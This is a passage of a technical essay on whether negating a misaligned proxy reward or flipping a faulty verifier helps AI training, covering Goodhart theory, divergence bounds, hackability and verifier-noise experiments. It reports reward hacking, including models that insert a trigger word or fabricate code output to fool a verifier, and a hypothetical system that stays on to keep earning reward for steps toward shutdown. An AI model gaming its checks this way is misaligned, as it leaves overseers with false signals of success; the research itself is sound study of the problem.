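The lower the lowest score is, the sooner the outputs with that score dominate as the negative weight grows. If the refusal in the first example scores −30 instead of −3 and nothing else changes, the correlation between g and r is still negative, but average g peaks at only 0.545, near β = −0.07, compared with 0.539 for the untouched assistant. The refusal is only one output in a thousand, but its lower score removes nearly all the benefit of negation.

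*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the general theory for policies that maximise a proxy. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. The paper proves that when a proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

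The construction sets a very high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above it to c/t. These outputs score at least t, so they add at least c to the average proxy score. The KL divergence is about (c/t)·log(1/P(r > t)), which goes to zero as t grows if the tail is heavy. Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. With c = 10 and t equal to one million, the policy changes about one output in 100,000. The KL divergence is 0.0003, and the average proxy score rises by 15. The average true reward hardly changes unless those few outputs have an extremely high or low true reward.

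Negating the proxy swaps the tails, so the result depends on the lower tail of the original scores. For a negative β, the normalising constant C is the average of exp(|β|·(−r)), and a tilted policy exists only if this average is finite. With a normal lower tail, the average is finite for every weight. If the lower tail shrinks like exp(−λs) at a distance s below zero, the average is finite only for |β| below λ. With a heavy lower tail, it is infinite for every negative weight, however small. An assistant with a finite number of possible outputs always has a finite C, but its policy can still collapse at a very small weight, as in the example of the refusal scored at −30.

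The measurements in *Catastrophic Goodhart* are reassuring about maximising a reward model, but the reassurance covers only high scores. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 replies from the chat model Llama 7B-chat with a public reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and found roughly normal scores with no sign of a heavy upper tail. They also ran an automated search for token sequences with very high scores. Using the best one in 1% of replies would add only about 0.02 to the average score, at a KL divergence of about 13. They did not search for very low scores, and the histogram of the 16,000 scores is skewed left, so the lower tail is the longer one. A left skew does not imply a heavy tail, but anyone planning to negate this reward model would want to run the same search for low scores first.

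Light tails alone do not guarantee a good outcome. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. For a negated proxy, the corresponding condition is that −r equals the true reward plus independent noise, and few proxies meet it.

Without independence the result can fail even if the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The paper's example has a normally distributed true reward V, with normal errors when V is between −1 and 1 and no error otherwise. Selecting for ever higher totals then favours outputs within that band. (The paper gives the limit of V as 0. It should be 1, because outputs at the top of the band need the least help from the error. Either way the gain is capped.)

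El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine how badly selection can fail when only the top-scoring fraction of outputs is kept. If the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it with a power-law tail, the average true reward rises as the fraction shrinks, then falls back to where it started, because very strict selection picks outputs for their error alone. For such errors, their rough rule is to keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of outputs, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. That is nearly half of all outputs for ρ = 0.9 and 14% for ρ = 0.99. By the same rule, a developer negating a proxy with a correlation of −0.9 should discard little more than the half that scores higher on the original proxy. For log-normal errors, their calculations suggest that the average true reward rises, falls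 and rises again, though they warn that this numerical result may not be reliable.

Their worst case is closest to the refusal. They let the thickness of the error's tail depend on the true reward, while keeping the error's average at zero and its variance the same for every output. If the tail is thickest for the worst outputs, the average true reward falls toward minus infinity as selection gets harder. Negating a proxy carries the same risk at the low end of the proxy's scale, if the outputs that the original proxy sometimes marks down by enormous amounts are mostly bad. Real reward models tend to give their lowest scores to refusals or nonsense, for reasons explained later.

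A lighter-tailed error is not always safer, either. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a goal that cannot fall below zero and a power-law error that tends to be large when the goal is small. Selecting for high proxy scores drives the goal's average value to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.

### A guarantee based on χ² divergence

One response is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalize a policy more heavily for making rare outputs common. The paper proves that limiting Rényi divergence also bounds the proxy reward, even for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. The best policy then multiplies each output's probability by a power of its score, cut off at zero, instead of by an exponential.

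The member of the family with order two is equal to log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖p) = Σ (π − p)²/p

*Correlated Proxies* uses χ² to bound the true reward itself. For a single prompt, let ρ be the correlation between g and r under the reference policy, and let σ_g and σ_r be their standard deviations. If ρ is positive, then any policy π that gives only outputs p can give satisfies

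(E_π[g] − E_p[g])/σ_g ≥ (1/ρ) × [(E_π[r] − E_p[r])/σ_r − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²(π‖p))]

To prove the bound, let z_g and z_r be g and r rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under p. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for is z_r − ρz_g, which has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under p. Moving from p to π changes its average by its covariance with π/p. The variance of π/p is χ², and a covariance can't exceed the product of the standard deviations, so the change is at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). The rest of the proxy gain must come from ρz_g, and dividing by ρ gives the bound.

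A negative ρ falls outside the paper's definition of a proxy, but if r has a negative correlation with g, then −r has a positive one of the same size and meets the definition. Substituting −r for r gives

(E_π[g] − E_p[g])/σ_g ≥ (1/|ρ|) × [(E_p[r] − E_π[r])/σ_r − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²(π‖p))]

The guarantee now improves as the proxy score falls, and the penalty term is unchanged. To optimise it, a developer would minimise E_π[r] + σ_r·√(1 − ρ²)·√χ².

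For the three outputs in the first example (with the refusal scored at −3), the bound is remarkably tight.

| Policy | KL | χ² | Guaranteed change in g | Actual change in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = −0.5 | 0.04 | 0.14 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| β = −1 | 0.39 | 6.6 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| β = −2 | 5.6 | 741 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Linear reweighting | 0.93 | 1.6 | +0.26 | +0.35 |

Refusals take over between β = −1 and β = −2, where KL divergence grows 14-fold and χ² more than 100-fold. The last row shows the kind of policy that a χ² penalty favours. It multiplies each probability by 1 − a·z_r, with a = 1.26, the largest value that leaves no probability negative. Flattery disappears, refusals rise to only 1.2%, and average g reaches 0.89, far higher than under any exponential tilt. Very strong optimisation would still lead to a policy that always refuses, but the slope of this rule would first have to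 grow a hundredfold.

The guarantee is weak when the correlation is weak. Its right-hand side is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/|ρ|, and the second factor is roughly |ρ|/2 for small correlations. *Correlated Proxies* also constructs cases with several states in which some policies are better than the reference policy but the bound is never positive, so following the bound means keeping the reference policy. The bound is conservative because it allows for every true reward with the given correlation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* explicitly optimizes for the worst case by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable of these rewards.

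When an agent's actions affect the situations it faces next, the divergence has to compare the two policies' occupancy measures. *Correlated Proxies* proves that penalising only differences in actions gives no comparable guarantee, because a slightly different insulin dose at each step can lead to very different glucose levels.

All the paper's experiments maximised proxies that were positively correlated with the true reward. In most of them, the best χ² penalty roughly matched or beat the best KL penalty, and training with no penalty was disastrous in all five environments. One of the proxies was average speed in traffic, which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had found was negatively correlated with the true reward across runs of their trained policies. Under a reference policy that imitates human drivers, the correlation is positive. A developer who relied on the negative correlation from the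 earlier study would have negated the proxy, when maximising it with a stronger penalty would have been enough.

The bound also assumes that ρ is known, but an estimate from ordinary samples can be wrong because it misses rare outputs that matter. A sample of 200 outputs from the assistant in the example has an 82% chance of containing no refusal. Without a refusal, the sample almost certainly contains both of the other two outputs. Their scores lie on a downward-sloping line, so the estimated correlation is −1 and the recommended penalty is zero.

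## Which proxies fail in both directions?

A proxy fails in both directions when strong optimisation for high scores and strong optimisation for low scores both leave the true reward below the reference policy's. In the earlier example of the assistant that rarely refuses, a single rare output caused this failure. In other cases the cause is the goal or what the proxy measures, and negating the proxy does not remove it.

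### Goals with a best value in the middle

An assistant can be too cautious or not cautious enough. Suppose r measures caution and has a standard normal distribution under the reference policy, and let g = −(r − c)², where c is the ideal amount. Tilting with weight β moves the average of r to β and leaves its variance at 1, so the average squared distance from the ideal is (β − c)² + 1. The change in average true reward is therefore

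G(β) − G(0) = c² − (β − c)² = β(2c − β)

If c = 0, average g changes by −β², so any nonzero weight β lowers it, whether positive or negative. If c is negative, a negative weight helps between 2c and 0 and hurts below 2c. With c = −0.5, the best weight is −0.5, which raises average g from −1.25 to −1. At β = −1, the gain is zero.

When c = 0, the correlation between g and r is zero, even though r determines g exactly, so neither r nor −r is useful as a reward. A different function of r does help. Tilting by −r² with weight 1 narrows the distribution to a variance of 1/3, which raises average g from −1 to −1/3.

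The length of a model's written reasoning behaves much like this. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) sorted ten answers to each of a set of maths problems by length, and found that one model's accuracy rose with length at first and then declined. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), lists several other studies with the same pattern, and adds that wrong answers often have longer reasoning than right ones. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared lengths only within each question. Length mattered mainly on questions the model sometimes got right, where accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct answer. These results suggest that a mild penalty on length could help, but a strong one would not.

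A training run in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) shortened a model's answers too much. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 per token (a word or piece of a word). After 50 steps, the small Llama model's answers to school maths problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had dropped from 53.9% to 35.6%. The optimiser was working properly, because on those figures the shorter answers gained 0.245 in reward from avoided penalties and lost only 0.183 from lower accuracy.

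Response length can also shrink or grow too much when nobody is trying to optimise it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), rewarding only the final answer made responses shrink almost to nothing. Adding a reward for good reasoning steps, without a length penalty, made them grow until training became unstable. With both the extra reward and the penalty, length stayed steady.

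### What the proxy leaves out

A school that pays its teachers for good maths results may lose its music lessons. Fining them for good maths results would ruin the maths without bringing back the music. Economists have studied the effects of such payments for decades. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that agents shift their effort towards whatever tasks their employer can measure, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI.

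Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a general model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The state of the world is a list of L attributes that people care about, and the true utility is continuous and strictly increasing in each. Limited resources are represented by a constraint function, also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, that must stay at or below zero. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy is a continuous, strictly increasing function of fewer than L attributes. A robot gradually changes the state within the constraint until the proxy is as high as possible.

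If the state converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

Gains elsewhere might make up for a low value of the omitted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that they can't under exactly one condition, which is that for every u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u, ignoring the floors, is compact (closed and bounded). No attribute can then rise or fall for ever while utility stays at or above u. This condition holds if and only if, for every u, every such proxy and every omitted attribute, a low enough floor for that attribute guarantees that fully optimising the proxy leaves utility no higher than u.

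In this two-attribute example, maximising the proxy and maximising its negation both fail. Let the intended objective be g = log a + log b, with a + b at most 10, and let the proxy be a alone. The best state is a = b = 5, where g = 3.22. Maximising a pushes b to its floor. If that floor is 1, the result is a = 9 and g = 2.20. If it is 0.1, g is about −0.01, and as the floor approaches zero, g falls without limit. Negating the proxy pushes a to its own floor instead, and for the same floor value, g is at best the same as before.

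Maximising a uses up the resources it takes from b, whereas minimising a only releases resources, which b may not use. Suppose we start at a = 8 and b = 2, where a's share is too large and negation seems like the right idea. If b grows to fill the space as a shrinks, g rises from 2.77 to 3.22 at a = 5, then falls back to 2.77 at a = 2. If b stays at 2, g falls as soon as a does.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only maximisation, but their condition also covers a negated proxy. Among states with utility of at least u, compactness also puts a lower limit on each attribute that the proxy counts. A robot that minimises the proxy pushes each of those attributes to its lowest possible value. If any of these values is below the limit for that attribute, utility ends up below u, whatever happens to the omitted attributes.

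Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. None can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If they start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, utility is 16. Maximizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement raises those two to 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a utility of 14.1. Maximizing the negated proxy reduces revenue and engagement to zero, which leaves a utility of 12 if diversity and well-being don't change, and 14.1 if they increase as far as they can.

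The paper's remedy is for a person to revise the proxy at regular intervals as the balance of attributes changes. In the two-attribute example, each revised proxy would reward whichever of a and b is currently scarcer.

### Means mistaken for ends

A proxy that rewards the right goal can still fail because it also rewards the steps towards that goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for those steps can be enough, using an example with three states. The common state gives a true reward of 0 per step, the instrumental goal gives −1, and the terminal goal gives a large reward M. In the first two states, the agent can stay or try to move on. An attempt to leave the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε. Moving on from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, after which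 the agent returns to the common state.

Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01, and suppose the proxy is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it gives +5 instead of −1. The reference policy chooses at random between staying and moving.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Always move (best for the true reward) | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Maximise the proxy: stay at the instrumental goal | 5.00 | −1.00 |
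| Minimise the proxy: stay in the common state | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agent can visit the terminal goal only about once in a hundred steps, so it earns more proxy reward by collecting the instrumental goal's 5 points at every step on the way there. This behavior gets the lowest possible true reward. Negating the proxy makes the instrumental goal worth −5 and the terminal goal −100, so the agent never leaves the common state. It then does no harm but achieves nothing, and the random policy does better than the policies trained on the proxy or its negation.

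Ordinary data would give no warning. Over the states that the reference policy visits, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.996.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version. Let V be the value of a state, meaning the reward above the long-run average that an optimal agent can expect from there on. Suppose the proxy mixes the true reward with V. Then for any fixed share of V, however small, maximising the proxy gives −1 per step once M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof shows that for a share of 10%, M above 900 and ε below 1/30 suffice.

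Standard reward learning can produce a proxy that consists entirely of V. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state, and judge each step by its reward plus the value of the state it leads to. If the learning method assumes they judge only the immediate reward, then with enough comparisons linking all the states, it learns V plus a constant. In the example, the common state then gets 0, the instrumental goal about 97 and the terminal goal about 99. The common state still scores lowest, so minimising this proxy again leaves the agent idle.

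In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained with a learned reward stopped at the top rung and stayed there. Penalising the top rung would keep the agent off the ladder, and so away from the key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine a system whose designers want it to shut down. If the proxy rewards steps towards shutdown, the system may stay on to keep taking them. If the proxy were negated, the system would avoid those steps and still stay on.

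Ng, Harada and Russell published a better fix in 1999. It rewards the agent for progress and subtracts the same amount for going back, adjusted for any discounting. The agent then gains no net reward from loitering or going in circles, and the ranking of policies does not change.

### Unrelated extremes

Some proxies track the goal well on the outputs people normally see, but not at all on outputs outside that range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this extremal Goodhart, one of the four kinds that Manheim and Garrabrant list. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model may learn to prefer longer answers even when the extra length no longer improves quality. The researchers expect this kind of failure to account for most of the decline in their gold scores.

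Data from the middle of a proxy's range, though, is weak evidence about either extreme. Suppose r has a standard normal distribution, and g = −r for scores between −2 and 2 but averages zero at every score outside that range. About 95% of outputs fall where g = −r, so a developer has good grounds for a negative weight. Average g peaks at about 0.69 near β = −1.5, falls to 0.04 by β = −4, and then approaches zero. With a positive weight, average g drops to about −0.69 near β = 1.5 and then also approaches zero.

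In this version, outputs at the proxy's extremes are only average. Real ones are likely to be worse, since most strings of words are poor answers to any question. If g averages −3 beyond the limits, the policy ends up with an average g of −3 under either sign of the proxy. Heavy-tailed error adds to the problem because even a small weight on the proxy can then push the policy to the extremes.

### How good must a negated proxy be?

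A negated proxy is safe to optimise however hard and by whatever route only if it and the intended reward are unhackable, a term that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. A tie under one of the rewards does not count as a disagreement.

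Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions and every state reachable. The set of policies must contain an open set, meaning it includes some policy and every policy close enough to it. Under those conditions, if two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value, they rank all the policies in the set identically. The set of all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, meets the condition. So does the set of all policies whose reward is within a fixed distance of the best achievable, so the result still holds when bad policies are excluded.

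When applied to the true reward g and the negated proxy −r, the theorem implies that −r is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as g does, which means that r ranks them in exactly the reverse order. Since r is unhackable only if its own ranking matches g's, both r and −r are hackable whenever r's ranking neither matches g's nor exactly reverses it.

A short proof uses Karwowski and colleagues' angle θ between the projected true reward and the projected proxy. Let u_g and u_r be unit vectors along those two projections, respectively. A small step in the direction −u_r − u_g changes the negated proxy at a rate proportional to 1 + cos θ and the true reward at a rate proportional to −(1 + cos θ). This step therefore raises the negated proxy and lowers the true reward at every angle except 180°. A step in the direction u_r − u_g raises the original proxy and lowers the true reward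 at every angle except 0°. If the set of policies is open, a small enough step in either direction stays within it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) generalises this argument to agents that plan with a flawed model of their environment. It also corrects a second theorem by Skalse and colleagues. They had claimed that for any reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, there is another reward that is unhackable, not constant, and not equivalent to the first. This fails if the policies' occupancy measures all lie on one line, because every reward that is not constant then ranks the policies in one order or its exact reverse.

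That exception is the only setting where negating a misaligned proxy always moves the policy toward the intended objective. A choice between two replies to a single prompt is an example, because every policy lies on a line between "always the first" and "always the second". With three replies, the policies fill a triangle, and a proxy can be misaligned without being the opposite of the intended reward.

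On a finite set of policies, a proxy can be unhackable while its negation is hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a worse choice above a better one. The negated proxy is hackable because it scores cleaning nothing above cleaning the whole house.

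Hackability is a strict standard, and its inventors say it is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if any bad pair of policies exists, even one an optimiser may never find. They worry less about complicated behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true reward, since a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change by accident. With a negated proxy, the worrying behaviour scores low on both the proxy and the true reward, and is often very simple, such as cleaning nothing. The three-state example also fails the looser test from *Correlated Proxies*, since the reference policy does better than policies optimised for either the proxy or its negation.

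### Does a proxy have to fail?

None of this makes failure a logical consequence of using a proxy. Stuart Armstrong makes the point in *The reverse Goodhart problem* with a simple construction. Let U be a proxy that closely matches a goal V in ordinary circumstances, and define a second goal

V′ = 2U − V

The proxy U matches V′ as closely as it matches V, since V′ exceeds U by as much as V falls short of U. If maximising U eventually lowers V, then V′ must rise more than twice as fast as U while V is falling.

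For instance, let U have a standard normal distribution and let V = U − U²/4, so V′ = U + U²/4. Both goals have a correlation of 0.94 with the proxy under the reference policy. The table shows how much each average changes when the policy is tilted by U.

| β | Proxy U | Goal V | Goal V′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | +6 | −3 | +15 |
| +2 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| −2 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| −6 | −6 | −15 | +3 |

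Strongly optimising U in either direction harms V and helps V′, because V is highest at U = 2 and falls on both sides, while V′ is lowest at U = −2 and rises on both sides.

Several people who replied to Armstrong thought the construction was a cheat, because people choose a proxy for a goal they already have, whereas V′ is defined using the proxy. Armstrong replied that the relationship is symmetric, because V equals 2U − V′. He thought that if people expect real goals to behave like V, it must be because of something they know about human values. He suggested that those values may be fragile, meaning that many different things have to go right together.

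Another commenter argued, more usefully, that two quantities that move together in familiar conditions will not generally do so in extreme ones unless there is a good reason. Pushing national income to an extreme should break its link with human flourishing, because there is no such reason for them to stay linked. But there is a reason for national income to keep moving with "twice national income minus flourishing", since income is part of both.

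This is a reason to expect trouble from a proxy supported only by a correlation, but it doesn't show that trouble is inevitable. Optimising a proxy can also keep improving the goal for ordinary reasons, as in the joint normal case, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call "benign". The commenter's argument doesn't favour a negative weight either, since a correlation with no good reason behind it is as likely to break at low scores as at high ones.

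Because V and V′ always add up to 2U, any policy that lowers the average of U must lower the average of at least one of them. A developer who sees only ordinary outputs and a correlation of 0.94 can't tell which of the two goals they have. To find out, they would have to judge some outputs with extreme scores or know whether the goal peaks in the middle.

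## If a verifier is wrong more often than right, does flipping it restore learning?

Flipping restores learning if the verifier accepts incorrect answers at a higher rate than correct ones and its mistakes are random. A verifier can be wrong more often than right and still accept correct answers at a higher rate, in which case its signal can be useful without flipping. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can learn, flipping can reinforce a different undesired behavior.

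A verifier marks each output right or wrong, for example by comparing a final answer with an answer key or by running code against tests. Developers use verifiers to train models on maths and programming. The true reward g is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. The proxy r is 1 if the verifier marks the output right and 0 if it marks it wrong. Because r has only two values, it has no long tail of extreme scores, so negation ought to be safest here.

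### From verdicts to updates

A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of outputs for each prompt and compares their verdicts. The advantage of output i is

A_i = (r_i − m)/s

where m is the group's average verdict and s is the standard deviation. Each update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, then m = 0.25 and s = 0.43, so the accepted answers get +1.73 each and the rejected ones −0.58. If all eight get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

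Flipping the verifier replaces r with 1 − r. The average becomes 1 − m and the standard deviation stays the same, so the new advantage is

((1 − r_i) − (1 − m))/s = −A_i

Every advantage changes sign. Using −r as the reward would have the same effect, because GRPO subtracts any constant along with the mean.

### Youden's index

A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect outputs it accepts. Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR, is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect outputs at the same rate, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

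Suppose the verifier's errors depend only on whether the output is correct. The average verdict is then TPR when g = 1 and FPR when g = 0, and one formula covers both cases:

E[r | g] = FPR + J·g

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) use this formula to explain why J matters so much. Subtracting GRPO's group average removes the constant FPR and leaves the true reward multiplied by J. A flipped verifier accepts correct outputs at rate 1 − TPR and incorrect ones at rate 1 − FPR, so its index is (1 − TPR) − (1 − FPR) = −J.

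A verifier's accuracy doesn't determine the sign of J. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct. A verifier that accepts all of those and 60% of the rest is wrong on 54% of answers, but J is +0.4, and flipping it would be a mistake. A verifier that rejects every correct answer and accepts 5% of the incorrect ones is right on 85.5% of answers, but J is −0.05. When most answers are wrong, a verifier can be accurate just by rejecting nearly everything.

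J also determines the sign of the covariance from the earlier sections, because Cov(g, r) = c(1 − c)J when a fraction c of outputs are correct. This holds for any pattern of errors, so a small negative weight helps exactly when J is negative on the reference policy's outputs.

The result holds at any weight if the verifier's errors are drawn independently each time an answer comes up. The average verdict is then a constant plus J·g, so tilting by it with weight β gives the same policy as tilting by the truth with weight βJ. If β and J are both negative, their product is positive, and accuracy approaches 100% as β becomes more negative. If the verifier instead always accepts the same wrong answer, the policy can learn to give it.

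### The coding experiments

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how training proceeds under random errors. Let b be the probability that the model answers a given prompt incorrectly. The average advantage of correct outputs exceeds that of incorrect ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct output and one kind of incorrect output, the log-odds of an incorrect answer change at a rate of −η·b(1 − b)·J/σ, where η is the learning rate. Converting log-odds to a probability brings in another factor of b(1 − b), so

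db/dt = −η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)²

If J is positive, b falls towards zero; if J is negative, b rises towards one; and if J is zero, b does not move systematically in either direction. The size of J affects only the speed. Flipping the verdicts changes the sign of J but leaves σ the same, because σ² is the acceptance rate times the rejection rate.

Timing also matters, because the equation implies that learning stops as b approaches one. A model that never gives a correct answer is never rewarded for one. If a model answers a prompt correctly 12.8% of the time at first, but only 0.16% of the time after training on a verifier with negative J, flipping the verifier after that training makes learning about 5,000 times slower than flipping it at the start. It would be much better to go back to the original model and flip the verifier from the start.

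Rad and colleagues show that with a KL penalty, b settles strictly between zero and one, above the reference policy's value if J is negative and below it if J is positive. Flipping a verifier with negative J therefore still lowers b, but no longer to zero.

They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with eight outputs per group and no KL penalty. They randomly corrupted a test suite's verdicts and measured accuracy on 594 other problems, averaging over five runs per setting. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 12.8%.

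| J | Incorrect outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Final accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The runs move in the directions the theory predicts, but not at the predicted speeds. In the equation, speed depends on J/σ, so at the start the J = −0.1 run should move about 30% as fast as the J = 0.3 run that accepted incorrect outputs, and about 13% as fast as the J = 0.3 run that rejected correct ones. Yet the model in the J = −0.1 run lost nearly all its ability in the time those two runs took to gain two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest one possible reason: a failing model may write longer outputs, and their software gives zero reward to any that exceed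 the length limit, which adds false negatives and lowers J further. Whatever the cause, there is no reason to expect a flip to restore ability as quickly as the unflipped verifier destroyed it. Interpolation between the rows for J = 0 and J = 0.3 puts the gain from the flipped verifier at only 1 to 1.5 points.

Rad and colleagues report no run on the flipped verdicts of the J = −0.1 verifier, and Gupta and Joshi's table of training outcomes lists none from any other study. This hardly matters for random errors, because flipping a verifier with negative J makes it statistically identical to an ordinary one with positive J. For instance, flipping a verifier that accepts 80% of incorrect outputs and 10% of correct ones gives the verifier in the J = 0.7 row. It would still be worth testing a flipped version of a real verifier with negative J, since that verifier's errors would probably not be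 random.

Even with random errors, a positive J doesn't guarantee that every model learns. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the maths benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, where J is 0.4. That collapse doesn't support flipping the verifier, because a flip would have made J negative.

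### Errors that the policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract several decimal numbers, using verifiers whose errors followed a rule. One verifier accepted every correct answer and also any output containing the word "python". The small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base got 85.6% of problems right after training with a clean verifier and 0.6% after training with the "python" verifier. The larger OLMo3-7B got 93.5% and 2.0%, respectively.

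Besides inserting the word, the models learned to write Python-like code that was never run and to make up its output. When the trigger was "Certainly", they mostly opened with that word and then did the arithmetic properly. Qwen's accuracy levelled off at 64.3% in that case.

J was never negative in the "python" runs. The verifier accepted all correct answers, so J was 1 − FPR, which fell towards zero as the model filled its outputs with code. A developer tracking J would have seen a good verifier slowly become uninformative, but no sign that it needed flipping.

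Accuracy can still collapse, as in this invented example. Suppose the model works 90% of problems by hand and gets 22% of those right, and writes code for the other 10% and gets 2% of those right.

| Output | Share of outputs | Verdict | Flipped verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, correct | 19.8% | 1 | 0 |
| By hand, incorrect | 70.2% | 0 | 1 |
| With code, correct | 0.2% | 1 | 0 |
| With code, incorrect | 9.8% | 1 | 0 |

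Here J is 0.88. An exact tilt towards accepted outputs would raise accuracy from 20% to as much as 67%, because it would multiply the probability of every accepted output by the same factor. But a model can't select correct outputs directly; it selects a method that works only some of the time. Writing code gets an average verdict of 1 and working by hand gets 0.22, so if training changes the choice of method faster than it improves the arithmetic, the model will shift to code and accuracy will fall towards 2%. Verdict and truth are positively related across outputs but negatively related across methods.

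As the last column shows, a flip would reward incorrect answers without the word "python". The model would learn to stop writing code and to give wrong answers. Accuracy therefore ends up near zero whether or not the verifier is flipped. Egashira and colleagues prevented the collapse by using a clean verifier at every second step, but using it at every tenth step only slowed the collapse.

A verifier that checked only for the word would be a better candidate for flipping. With the same invented numbers, it accepts 1% of correct outputs and 12% of incorrect ones, so J is −0.11. The flipped verifier rewards every output without the word, which raises accuracy from 20% to 22%. Once the policy stops using the word, every output gets the same verdict and learning stops. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, flipping a verifier with the same J would raise accuracy to 100%. Flipping helps in both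 cases, but when a word triggers the error, it only removes the policy's habit of using that word.

The trigger's success rate also matters. When "python" caused a false acceptance 80% of the time instead of always, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse, then recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger and training was close to normal. This fits the account of competing methods, since working by hand yields more reward once its accuracy exceeds the trigger's success rate.

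Egashira and colleagues then tested about 60 three-word triggers. For each, they measured the average advantage, under a perfect verifier, of the outputs that contained it. This "conditional advantage" is negative if those outputs tend to be worse than the others in their group. It was −0.13 for "reason step by" and −0.14 for "let me verify". "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the initial outputs, and the model ended up repeating its instructions and scoring about 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% and disappeared during training, and the model scored 89%. In general, triggers with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if they were common and did little harm if they were rare.

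The starting model can matter as much as the verifier. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty rule had no effect on it. J therefore depends on both the verifier and the policy, and a value measured on one model's outputs may not apply to another's.

Rejecting correct answers is usually less harmful. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to get past the language detector by repeating English words, and both then got better at arithmetic. If someone had flipped the verifier because it rejected almost every correct answer, it would have rewarded every incorrect answer in any language.

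### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

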